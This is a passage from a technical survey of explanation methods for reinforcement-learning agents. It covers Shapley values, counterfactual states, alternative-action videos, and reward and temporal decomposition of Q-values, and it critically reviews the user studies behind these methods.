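A variant that takes less computation skips the first network. Whenever training requires v(C), it picks one random state that matches the known features and uses the agent's action probability there. Each sample is a poor estimate, but the errors average out over training. On the small game, this halved the total number of updates and was as accurate as using the exact v(C). In a game with billions of states, finding a state that matches 20 known features could be difficult.

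FastSVERL can also learn alongside the agent, so that the explanations adjust as the policy changes. The errors rose sharply during rapid improvements in the agent's performance when the explanation networks were updated only once or twice per agent update, but stayed fairly low with 10 or 50 updates.

Approximation is a particular problem for contrasts. We can attribute two Q-values separately and subtract the results if the credits are exact, but if they are estimated, the shared part of the Q-values cancels and the errors don't. With action gaps as small as those in Seaquest, even 1% errors in attributing each Q-value would be large enough to hide the contrast. Training the networks on the contrast itself would be safer. The same training method would work, although Beechey and Şimşek did not test this.

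### Shapley values for Atari agents

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) applies Shapley values to agents that play games from screen images, including Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with DQN, A2C and PPO. A convolutional network reduces the last four frames to 16 numbers, which are the features that receive credit. This reduction makes the calculation feasible, but a credit for "feature 7" means little until someone works out what that feature represents on the screen.

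Their definition of v(C) follows SVERL's behaviour game for agents that output probabilities. For an agent that always picks a single action, such as a greedy one, they average the action numbers. This makes sense in their example with two actions numbered −1 and 1, where a positive credit means the feature favours the second action. But Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, and averaging actions 2 and 4 to get action 3 is meaningless if the numbers are just labels. Beechey and colleagues had warned against this in 2023. Giving the greedy agent's chosen action a probability of 1 and the others 0, then averaging the probabilities, avoids the problem.

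One result does illustrate what a behaviour attribution should look like. The A2C agent took the same action throughout the recorded games, and all 16 features got almost no credit. Its estimate of the state value may well have varied from screen to screen, but nothing on the screen affected its actions.

Qian and colleagues also trained simple models to imitate the agents using the same 16 features. Decision trees generally did better than linear or logistic regression. The researchers used the Shapley values only to describe which features the agents rely on, not to train these models.

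## Counterfactual states and alternative actions

Another way to explain a choice is to describe something that did not happen. When the driving agent moves right, we could show a *counterfactual state*, which here is a slightly different road on which the agent would have stayed in its lane. Or we could leave the road as it is and show what would have followed if the agent had taken an *alternative action*, such as staying in its lane. Counterfactual Shapley Values divide a difference in Q-values among the features, so they provide neither kind of explanation, despite their name.

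### The smallest change that changes the action

Let a be the action the agent chose in state s, and a′ the action we want to ask about. A counterfactual state is the state s′ that solves this problem:

minimise distance(s, s′)

subject to Q(s′,a′) > Q(s′,k) for every other action k, and s′ being a realistic state of the game

If we only want to know what would make the agent do something else, a′ can be any action other than a.

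The condition depends only on which Q-value is highest, so adding the same amount to all of them does not change the nearest counterfactual state. In the driving example, that state is the current one with the car removed. Removing both the car and the fuel would also make the agent stay in its lane, but it changes one more feature than necessary.

Counterfactual states depend even less on the rewards than contrasts do. The penalty for moving left with fuel in the tank changed the fuel's score in the contrast between right and left, but it doesn't change any counterfactual state, because the agent still takes the same action in every state.

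Some questions, such as "why not left?", can't be answered with a counterfactual state. Moving right is always worth 0.5 more than moving left, whatever the fuel and traffic, so there is no state in which the agent would choose left. The contrast of 0.5 still shows that left was a close second.

### Exact search in small games

When a state consists of a few separate facts, a program can find the nearest counterfactual states by exhaustive search. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) starts from the present state and looks up the agent's action in every state one step away, then two steps away, and so on. A step either changes a number by 1 or replaces a category with any other. The search also returns the *robustness region*, the connected set of states around the present one in which the agent's action stays the same.

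One experiment applies this to a DQN that drives a taxi around a small grid. In one state, the taxi is at the passenger's location and the trained agent picks the passenger up. The robustness region contains just three states, which differ only in the passenger's destination. Moving the taxi one square, or putting the passenger somewhere else, changes the action. Like the fuel in the driving example, the destination affects how long the trip will take, and so the return, but not whether to pick up the passenger now.

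A small region doesn't necessarily mean a bad decision, since a pickup is right in very few states. In another state, where the taxi had to drive south, a half-trained agent went north and its region contained only that state, while the fully trained agent went south and its region contained 125 states.

The distances between states depend on how the user describes the game. Elashkin and Grumberg treat the passenger's location as a category, so moving the passenger anywhere counts as one step, while moving the taxi four squares counts as four. Describing the passenger's location by coordinates could make a different state the nearest.

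### Generating a changed screen

A video game has too many possible screens to search them all, and many of the screens nearest to the original would be useless as explanations. Sundar changed the agent's action in Freeway by adding faint noise to a frame, but a person looking at that frame would learn nothing from it. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to generate realistic alternatives.

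*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for generating counterfactual states for Atari agents that output action probabilities. An encoder compresses the current frame into 16 numbers, and a generator redraws the frame from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and redrawn frames.

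With only this loss, the generator does not use the probabilities, because the 16 numbers already contain all the information required to produce the picture. The researchers therefore trained a third network, a discriminator, to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, and trained the encoder to make the discriminator's predictions as uncertain as possible. The generator then has to get its information about the action from the probabilities, so changing them changes the picture.

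To choose new probabilities, the method looks for a small change in the agent's last hidden layer. Yet another network compresses that layer into a list of numbers w, so that small changes to w still correspond to plausible internal states. The search then finds the w′ that minimises

‖w′ − w‖² + log(1 − π(a′|w′))

The first term keeps w′ close to w, and the second falls as action a′ becomes more likely. The method converts w′ back into action probabilities, and the generator produces a frame from these and the original 16 numbers. The procedure does not check whether the agent would take action a′ if it saw the finished frame.

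Thirty people rated how realistic the frames looked on a scale from 1 to 6. Real Space Invaders frames averaged 4.97, generated frames averaged 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the method averaged 1.93. Some generated frames had obvious faults, such as a Seaquest frame with two submarines.

Olson and colleagues then asked 60 people to tell a normal Space Invaders agent from one that could not see its own ship. Each person watched both agents play, guessed which was faulty, studied 20 counterfactuals and guessed again. Half saw generated frames. The other half saw the most similar real frame, out of 25 million, in which the agent had acted differently:

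| | Generated frames | Similar real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Found the faulty agent, before | 57% | 63% |
| Found the faulty agent, after | 90% | 47% |
| Named the fault, after | 60% | 17% |

The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, which confused people. In the generated frames, the faulty agent's ship never moved, and people could notice this over ten examples.

This is a strong result for finding a fault, but it doesn't test whether the pictures separate value from choice. A ship the agent can't see affects neither the agent's estimate of the return nor its choice of action, so a good map of the state value could have exposed the same fault.

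### GANterfactual-RL

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treated the task as translation between groups of images. They sorted an agent's frames by the action it took and trained a network called StarGAN to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another. The generator receives a frame and a target action, and outputs a new frame. Its training combines three losses:

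- The adversarial loss is low when a second network, the discriminator, can't tell the new frame from a real one.
- The classification loss is low when the discriminator, which also learns to predict the agent's action from a frame, predicts the target action.
- The reconstruction loss is low when translating the new frame back to the original action restores the original frame.

The method needs only frames and actions, so it works for any agent, including a DQN. But the generator never trains against the agent itself, only against the discriminator's imitation of it. Huber and colleagues therefore measured how often the real agent took the target action when it saw the new frame:

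| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | Olson and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, usual rewards | 59% | 28% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, can't see its ship | 53% | 17% |

The Pac-Man agents had five actions and the Space Invaders agents had six, so the older method did about as well as picking actions at random. GANterfactual-RL did much better but still failed in 30% to 54% of cases. A picture that fails this check isn't a counterfactual state, and it is easy to check each picture before showing it.

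The agents normally see four successive frames. The generator produces only one, and the researchers showed the agent four copies of it, which removes all movement. The lack of movement could by itself change the agent's action. Showing the agent four copies of the original frame would reveal how often this happens.

In a study with the three Pac-Man agents, people saw five frames per agent, with or without counterfactuals, and picked the objects that mattered most to that agent's strategy. They averaged 0.80 out of 3 points without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL, which was significantly better than both of the others. However, the counterfactuals did not help people choose the better agent for a given goal, and people were no more satisfied with them than with the plain frames.

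The gain in understanding may be somewhat overstated. Each group started with 30 people, and the researchers excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group but none from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which could not apply to the group that had none.

### How value can return

The test for a counterfactual state doesn't depend on the fuel level, but a generator can still change that level. Suppose again that the driving agent has only been in two states, one with fuel and a car ahead and the other with neither. It moves right in the first and stays in the second. A generator trained on these states will turn the first into the second, so the picture will show a clear road and an empty fuel gauge. The picture correctly shows a state in which the agent stays, but a viewer could easily conclude that the agent moved right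 because it had fuel.

None of GANterfactual-RL's losses would prevent this. The reconstruction loss penalises only changes that the generator can't undo, and the generator can refill the tank when it converts the frame back. The adversarial loss even encourages the mistake, because a full tank on a clear road never appears in the training frames, so the discriminator can identify it as fake.

In an Atari game, the score display could change in the same way if the agent tends to take one action early in the game and another later. Huber and colleagues cropped out the score and the remaining lives, but only to stop people from using them to see which agent was doing better. They left the maze's remaining pellets visible, and the number of pellets also indicates how far the game has progressed.

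The distance measure doesn't reliably prevent irrelevant changes. Changing a digit of the score affects few pixels, while removing a large car affects many, so a distance measured in pixels favors the irrelevant change. Olson and colleagues measure distance in the agent's last hidden layer, but in their agents this layer also feeds the output for the state value. If two changes both produce the target action, the search may select one simply because it changes the state value less.

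One remedy is to undo the changes one at a time. If we put the fuel back in the driving example, the agent still stays, so the fuel was irrelevant. If we put the car back, the agent moves right again. Gajcin and Dusparic describe growing spheres, a method for classifiers that restores features to their original values in this way as long as the new classification holds.

Another approach is to make only known changes to the screen. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) learns a map of the important regions of the screen and removes the highest-ranked ones. In one frame of Seaquest, removing a shark changed the action from moving down and firing to moving down and right. In another, removing a diver stopped the submarine from moving up. Everything else on the screen stayed the same, so the removal must have caused the change, although the agent may have been reacting to the hole the object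 left.

### Sufficient changes and graded credit

A counterfactual state shows that a change is sufficient to produce a different action, but not how much each feature contributed. Removing the car makes the driving agent stay in its lane whether the car lowers the value of staying by 4 or by 20. The smooth road surface in the right-hand lane adds 0.4 to the value of moving right, but the explanation omits it because the agent would move right without it.

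If a feature can vary continuously, the size of the necessary change gives some information about the margin. When the car lowers the value of staying by 4, c has to fall from 1 to below 0.125, and when it lowers it by 20, c has to fall below 0.025. But these margins are in units of the input, so comparing them with a margin in litres of fuel requires deciding how many litres one car length is worth.

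Removing features one at a time can also miss redundant causes. Each of the two knights guarding b6, for example, looks irrelevant because the other is enough. A search for the smallest change that alters the action finds the pair if it considers changing several features at once, but unlike Shapley values, it can't divide the credit between them. If several changes tie for smallest, showing only one can mislead. For an agent that moves right only when there is a car ahead and a clear lane beside it, removing the car and blocking the lane explain the choice equally well.

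### States the agent can reach

Counterfactual methods for classifiers usually look for the example with the most similar features. Gajcin and Dusparic argue in their review that this is not enough for reinforcement learning, because two states with similar features can be many moves apart or have no path between them. Some features, such as the position of a fixed goal, can't change under the rules of the game. They also point out that an agent may choose an action because of its current goal or its preference between speed and safety, and that people may want to ask about a whole plan instead of a single action.

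Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one in which the agent would choose a′. They score each sequence by

loss = w₁R + w₂F + w₃S

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the importance of each term. R is the number of actions. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take them, which the method estimates by applying a softmax to the Q-values. S is the proportion of simulations in which the sequence fails to produce the desired choice, since chance may intervene. A tree search looks for the sequence with the lowest loss.

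The softmax makes F unreliable for a greedy agent. In the driving example, moving right has a softmax share of 0.611, although the agent always moves right. If the share stayed at 0.611 for three moves, F would be 1 − 0.611³ = 0.77 for a path the agent is certain to take. As with SARFA, multiplying all the rewards by the same number would change this figure.

Every state on such a path is possible, but it also includes everything else that changed along the way. By the time the driving agent has passed the car, it has burned some fuel. The counterfactual state would then have both a clear road and less fuel, and someone would still have to find out which difference affected the agent's choice.

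Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared the two approaches on an agent that moves bicycles between five docking stations. Each state had 38 features. They explained 100 decisions with a version of GANterfactual-RL for numbers and with three versions of RACCER:

| Method | Realistic states | Features changed | Time per explanation |
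|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | Under 1 millisecond |
| RACCER, tree search | 100% | 31% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER, future actions | 100% | 57% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER, changed past actions | 100% | 59% | 71 seconds |

GANterfactual-RL needed more than half a day of training before use, and 18% of the states it generated broke rules, such as the limit on how many bicycles a station can hold. Even the best method changed about 12 of the 38 features on average, which is a lot for a person to compare. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether people found any of the explanations useful.

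*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) works backwards from the action the user says the agent should have taken. That action implies a next state, and a network trained on reversed play predicts the state that would have come before it. Even if the predicted state fits the rules of the game, the agent wouldn't necessarily choose that action there, so this also needs to be checked by running the agent.

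### What would have followed

An explanation based on an alternative action keeps the state fixed and changes the action the agent takes in it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) introduced COViz, which forces the agent to take its second-best action once and then lets it follow its usual policy. A video shows seven steps of this future next to what actually happened.

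They trained three Double DQN agents to drive on a simulated motorway. The agents received different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. People watched four situations per agent and judged which of two things it cared about more. Some people saw COViz, some saw a chart of the Q-values by type of reward, and some saw both:

| Explanation | Correct, first study (115 people) | Correct, second study (49 people) |
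|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent only | 31% | |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Chart | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and chart | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, people did significantly better with the combination than with either explanation alone. How much COViz helps by itself is less clear. Amitai and colleagues call its results better than random, but guessing between two options would be right 50% of the time. In the second study, where everyone tried all three explanations, 53% ranked the combination last, even though it helped them most, and 57% ranked COViz first.

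As with contrasts, the second-best action isn't always the informative one. A video of the driving agent moving left would show another clear lane, while a video of it staying in its lane would show it stuck behind the car. COViz has a setting that selects other actions, but the studies did not test it.

Changing a single action may also have little effect. When Amitai and colleagues selected situations with large differences between Q-values, the agent usually went straight back to its original path, so the two videos were almost identical. They suggest forcing several actions in a row. *TalkToAgent* (2025) lets a user ask about a single action, a different style of behaviour or an entirely different policy, and compares the resulting states and rewards.

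### What a consequence adds to a difference in Q-values

On square 3 of the five-square game, moving right is worth 1.71 more than moving left, but we can't tell from this number what goes wrong after moving left. A simulation would show that the agent still gets the larger prize and loses only time.

If the Q-values are correct for the agent's policy, the two kinds of explanation fit together exactly:

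Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = average difference in discounted rewards over the first k steps + γᵏ × average difference in state value after k steps

The video shows the events behind the first term, and the second term covers everything after the video ends. COViz selects situations by the size of the difference in state value at the end, without counting the rewards along the way. In the five-square game, both futures end within seven steps, so that difference would be zero and COViz would treat the choice on square 3 as unimportant.

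Users can also compare consequences without watching two whole videos. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a method by van der Waa and colleagues that translates each future into a list of events, such as reaching the goal or falling into a trap, and reports only the events that follow the chosen actions but not the alternative.

The outcome of a single simulation may depend more on chance than on the action. Averaging over many simulations helps, as does simulating the chosen action and the alternative with the same random events. *Look Back* (2026) trains a model to predict what would have happened after another action if the random events had been the same, and tests it on the Chrome browser's dinosaur game. The purpose is to train better agents, but an explanation could use the same comparison.

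An agent acts on its predictions, which may differ from what a simulation shows would happen. If the agent avoids the left lane because it wrongly predicts a crash there, the simulation will show a safe drive. This reveals the mistake, but the wrong prediction that caused the choice appears only in the Q-values. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for such mistakes directly by searching for the smallest change to an agent's past actions that would have produced a better outcome.

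## Splitting action values by type of reward

A driving agent's reward might combine points for progress with penalties for collisions, fuel use and uncomfortable swerves. A single Q-value adds these together, so it can't show whether the agent changed lanes to avoid a crash or to save fuel. *Reward decomposition* keeps them apart. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, define the reward as a sum of named types. The agent receives a separate reward r_c for each type c and learns a separate action value Q_c(s,a) from it. The total decides the action:

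Q(s,a) = sum over types c of Q_c(s,a)

### One policy for every type

After taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, the agent finds the action a⁺ with the highest total Q-value in s′. It then updates every type using that same action:

Q_c(s,a) ← Q_c(s,a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a⁺) − Q_c(s,a) ]

Adding these updates over all types gives the ordinary Q-learning update. If the agent stores its values in a table, it therefore makes the same choices as an ordinary Q-learner with the same experience.

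An earlier method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), lets each type use its own best next action instead. This can go badly wrong. Take the five-square game with the lamp off, raise the smaller prize from 2 to 2.5 points, and treat the two prizes as two types. HRA learns these values:

| Move | Small prize | Large prize | HRA total | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 3, left | 2.25 | 7.29 | 9.54 | 7.29 |
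| Square 3, right | 1.82 | 9 | 10.82 | 9 |
| Square 4, left | 2.03 | 8.1 | 10.13 | 8.1 |
| Square 4, right | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Most of the totals are too high because they include both prizes, although reaching either one ends the game. The agent moves right from square 3 and left from square 4, so it goes back and forth forever and earns nothing. With the shared action a⁺, the small prize is worth 0 in all four rows because the best policy never collects it.

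Juozapaitis and colleagues saw a similar failure in Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs, monsters, gold and treasure that is small enough to calculate the true values for each type of reward. On a square next to the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. It did this because it predicted, as its separate Q-values showed, that any move continuing the episode would earn it gold as well as the treasure. The agent with the shared action learned the best policy, and its values for each type were very close to the true ones.

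A third option, SARSA, updates the values for each reward type using the exploring policy's next action, which may be random. The values then describe an agent that sometimes acts at random, unlike the finished greedy agent. Exploring less doesn't solve this, because the agent has to try actions it wouldn't normally choose in order to learn their values.

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, under the usual conditions for Q-learning, each Q_c converges to the return of type c under the best overall policy if the updates use the shared action and the values are stored in a table. The proof doesn't cover the deep Q-network they used for larger problems, which has a set of outputs for each reward type.

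### Tall bars and differences

People usually see the Q_c values as a bar chart. Suppose the driving agent's Q-values for moving right and staying, 10.5 and 7, split like this:

| Type | Right | Stay | Right minus stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| Collision | −1 | −7 | +6 |
| Fuel use | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Comfort | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Total | 10.5 | 7 | +3.5 |

Progress is the tallest bar for moving right, but staying would earn 2 more points for progress, so progress counts against moving right. The agent moves right to avoid a collision, even though the collision bar for moving right is one of the shortest.

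Splitting by type doesn't separate state value from advantage. Each type has its own share of both:

Q_c(s,a) = V_c(s) + A_c(s,a)

V_c(s) is the return of type c that the agent expects if it follows its policy. For a greedy agent, this equals Q_c for the chosen action, so the "Right" column is the state value split by type. A chart of the chosen action alone can't explain the choice. Subtracting one action's bars from another's removes V_c(s) from every type, just as subtracting whole Q-values removes V(s). Juozapaitis and colleagues call the result a reward difference explanation.

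The baseline for each reward type has to come from the action with the highest total value. Staying has the highest progress value, 16, but the agent will take the action with the highest total and earn 14 for progress. Staying therefore has an advantage of +2 for progress, although its total advantage is −3.5.

### Minimal sufficient explanations

A reward can have many types, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter explanation. Let Δ_c be the difference for type c between the preferred action and the alternative, and let d be the total size of the negative differences. The *minimal sufficient explanation* has two parts:

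- MSX⁺ is the smallest set of types whose differences add up to more than d.
- MSX⁻ is the smallest set of negative types whose sizes add up to more than v, where v is the sum of the differences in MSX⁺ without the smallest one.

MSX⁺ is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages that shows every advantage in MSX⁺ is needed. If several sets tie for smallest, the method picks the one with the largest total.

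In the example, the disadvantages are progress and comfort, so d = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. The collision difference of 6 exceeds their total, so MSX⁺ contains only collision. Removing collision leaves v = 0. Either disadvantage alone exceeds this, and the tie-break picks progress. The explanation is that the agent moves right to avoid a collision, despite making less progress.

If the collision difference were 3, right would lead by only 0.5. MSX⁺ would then have to include both collision and fuel use, which add up to 4. Without fuel use, v would be 3, and only the two disadvantages together would exceed that. The explanation would therefore include all four types and be no shorter than the full list.

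The length of the explanation also depends on how the designer divides the reward into types. Suppose the designer had split collisions into those with the car ahead and those with other traffic, worth +3 each. Neither alone outweighs the total disadvantage of 3.5, so MSX⁺ would contain both, and MSX⁻ would contain both disadvantages. The agent would behave as before, but its explanation would grow from two types to four.

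### Faults that a single Q-value hides

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the method on Lunar Lander, in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. They split the reward into eight types, including crashing, landing safely, fuel and four shaping rewards. Near the landing site, the explanation for firing the main engine consisted of shaping rewards for speed and distance to the pad. They found that the crash penalty barely mattered there or at most other decisions.

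This should worry a designer, since the shaping rewards are only there to help the agent learn. The potential-based shaping that Ng and colleagues described would change the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so it would cancel out of the differences between actions. These shaping rewards didn't cancel out, so either they weren't potential-based or the network had learned their values wrongly.

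The HRA agent sometimes chose to do nothing and crash, and its bars showed that this avoided penalties for fuel and speed. It also had large positive bars for some reward types that can only subtract points. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the training procedure, which produced small positive errors early on and then amplified them. These are good examples of debugging, though the people who found the faults had also built the method.

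### Reward bars and saliency maps in a user study

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people who had not studied computer science or AI. In a simple strategy game built for the study, the agent had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted each attack, then saw what the agent did along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

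| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone with bars against everyone without | 0.012 |
| Everyone with maps against everyone without | 0.086 |

Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with neither. The evidence for bars is stronger than the evidence for maps, but it doesn't show that bars are enough by themselves.

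The descriptions suggest what people learned from the bars. Of the 46 people who said the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. All eight people who noticed that the agent wrongly predicted large penalties for harming its own side, even when it attacked enemies, had also seen them. This fault came from training with SARSA. The agent had sometimes attacked friends at random while exploring, and its values still included the penalties for doing so. If about half the participants saw bars and the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight had seen them would be about 1 in 256. Maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, but this could easily be chance, since only 10 of the 15 people who mentioned it had seen maps.

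Neither explanation reliably helped people predict the next attack. The results varied widely between decision points, and nobody got better with practice. At three of the points, people with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) add that the combination demanded disproportionate mental effort.

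### Reward bars with summaries of behaviour

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combined reward-decomposition bars with summaries of an agent's behaviour. One study used motorway driving and had 127 participants; the other used Pac-Man and had 159. Participants saw either randomly chosen moments or moments where the choice of action mattered a lot, with or without the bars. They judged which of two reward types, such as speed or keeping to the right-hand lane, each agent gave more weight to.

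Bars improved the answers in both studies. Choosing important moments helped only in Pac-Man, and only when there were no bars. Combining the two was no better overall than showing bars with random moments. The combination may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. For a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people were right 55% of the time with the combination and 44% with bars and random moments, but this is weak evidence because the confidence intervals overlap.

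The task suited the bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because people had to compare reward types, which the bars show. The Pac-Man test was also partly circular, because the researchers had determined each agent's preferences from its actions and Q-values, and the bars display those Q-values. The researchers also showed bars only for the chosen action, so people saw the state value split by type. A tall bar for ordinary pills could just mean that the maze contained a lot of them.

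The agents in both studies used HRA. Their bars add up to the totals that decide the action, so they describe the choice correctly, but they may show predicted rewards that the agent will never collect. Amitai and colleagues also found that bars worked better with COViz videos than alone.

### Predicted features instead of reward types

A game that rewards only winning has no types to separate. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, therefore let the designer choose any features of the future that people can understand, such as how much damage each base will take. The network first predicts the total amount of each feature after an action, assuming that it then follows its own greedy policy. A second network, the combining function C, turns these predictions into a Q-value:

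Q(s,a) = C(predicted features after a)

Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward types and C adds them up.

This method explains the difference between two actions' Q-values. C can be any function, so subtracting one action's predictions from the other's doesn't show how much each predicted feature contributed. Lin and colleagues gradually change the predictions from those for the worse action to those for the better one and average the gradient of C along the way. Multiplying each feature's average gradient by its change gives contributions that add up exactly to the difference in Q-values.

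For example, suppose a delivery agent is paid per parcel, but only if it gets home safely, and C multiplies the predicted number of parcels by the predicted chance of getting home. A cautious route has 4 parcels and a 0.9 chance, for a value of 3.6. A risky route has 6 parcels and a 0.5 chance, for a value of 3. Along the path from the risky predictions to the cautious ones, the average gradient is 0.7 for parcels and 5 for safety. Parcels contribute −2 × 0.7 = −1.4 and safety contributes 0.4 × 5 = +2, which add up to the 0.6 difference in value between the routes.

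The agent has to learn this way from scratch. Lin and colleagues found that, over ten training runs per game, their agents performed no worse than ordinary deep Q-networks in Lunar Lander or Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In a strategy game, their agent with 17 features won almost every match.

The explanations also exposed mistakes. Near the right-hand end of the track, the Cart Pole agent pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirror image of that state, it should have pushed right. It pushed left again, towards the edge, because it gave too much weight to the pole's angle. Lin and colleagues had not yet tested whether other people could find such mistakes.

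### Splitting expected reward by time

A Q-value can also be split by when the rewards will arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the network several outputs per action, one for the expected discounted reward at each of the next N steps and a last one for all later rewards. These outputs add up to the Q-value, so they show how much each part of the future contributes to it. Subtracting one action's outputs from another's shows how much each part contributes to the difference between their Q-values.

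In the paper's example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins one after another or up to a chest worth 4 points. The Q-value is 3.52 for flying down and 3.26 for flying up. The outputs show that flying down earns about 0.9 at each of four steps, while flying up earns nothing until the chest. Both routes are worth 4 points, but the drone flies down because it gets most of them sooner that way.

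A small action gap can mean that one action would only delay a reward. In one frame of the Atari game Seaquest, firing at once brought a reward earlier than waiting did, but after that the predictions for the two actions were about the same, apparently because waiting would just delay the shot.

Towers and colleagues started from trained deep Q-networks and retrained them in about seven hours each. In the runs they report, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than the originals in Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. However, the explanations describe the retrained agents, which may not choose the same actions as the originals. Training only on the error in the total did not recover the rewards at each step. We should expect this, since many different sets of outputs have the same total, just as many pairs of V and A give the same Q-value.

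They also drew saliency maps for single steps. In one Breakout frame, the map for the next reward highlighted the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. This is only one frame, but it fits the suggestion that the bricks affect a deep Q-network's value estimates because they predict future points.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, leave the agent unchanged and train separate predictors of what will happen at each future step. If every event has a fixed reward, the predicted probabilities also split the Q-value by both reward type and time step. They tested this on a taxi that can run out of fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably collect its passenger after four or five steps, but with 9 it would refuel first.

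Comparing two actions again means subtracting their values. In one state, moving south carried about a 50% risk of running out of fuel, but moving east carried a similar risk and also meant a longer journey with a stop for fuel.

The predicted probabilities were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001. But the largest error for actions the agent wouldn't choose was 0.78, so a comparison can occasionally be badly wrong. The predictions, like simulation results, can also be inconsistent with the agent's own Q-values.

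### Choosing the types and their weights

Huber and colleagues point out that reward decomposition requires an agent and a reward function designed for it. *TalkToAgent* reduces the work by having a language model rewrite the reward function's code to return each type of reward separately. This method can separate only the terms that the code already contains, so it can't find reasons within a single reward for winning.

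Changing the weights of the reward types tests how sensitive the existing action values are to each type. If comfort counted four times as much, the comfort difference would be −6 instead of −1.5, and staying would lead by 1. But the bars show values for the agent's current way of driving, and an agent trained with more weight on comfort would also drive differently later. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026), which splits the value of footballers' actions into parts such as shots and possession, gives the same warning. Finding the values under a new policy takes more training.

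### From reward types to inputs

The bars show that the agent expects moving right to save 6 points in collisions, but not which part of the road makes it expect this. Anderson and colleagues addressed this by drawing saliency maps for each bar separately. A bar for one action still includes the state value for its type, so these maps have the same problem as maps of a whole Q-value. A better attribution target is the difference for one type:

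Q_c(s,a) − Q_c(s,b)

We can score each of the driving agent's features by removing it and measuring how the action values change. Suppose the car ahead lowers the collision value of staying by 3 points and the fuel-use value of staying by 1 point, because the agent would have to keep braking. Suppose also that the fuel in the tank adds 10 points to the progress value of every action.

| Target | Score of car ahead | Score of fuel in tank |
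|---|---|---|
| Collision, right only | 0 | 0 |
| Progress, right only | 0 | 10 |
| Collision, right minus stay | 3 | 0 |
| Fuel use, right minus stay | 1 | 0 |
| Progress, right minus stay | 0 | 0 |
| Comfort, right minus stay | 0 | 0 |

The bars for moving right don't show the car's influence at all, but the differences do. A feature's scores for the four differences add up to its score for the whole contrast, which is 4 for the car.

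The car accounts for only half of the collision difference. The other 3 points must come from something else, such as traffic joining from a slip road, and the collision bar doesn't show the two separately.

With many types and actions, this produces more maps than anyone could read, and Anderson and colleagues' participants already struggled with fewer. We could attribute only the types in the minimal sufficient explanation, but this can leave out part of a feature's effect. Here it would keep the car's 3 points for collision and drop its 1 point for fuel use. Removing the car would then seem to leave moving right ahead by 0.5, but the agent would actually stay in its lane. To check whether removing a feature would change the action, we need its score for the whole contrast.
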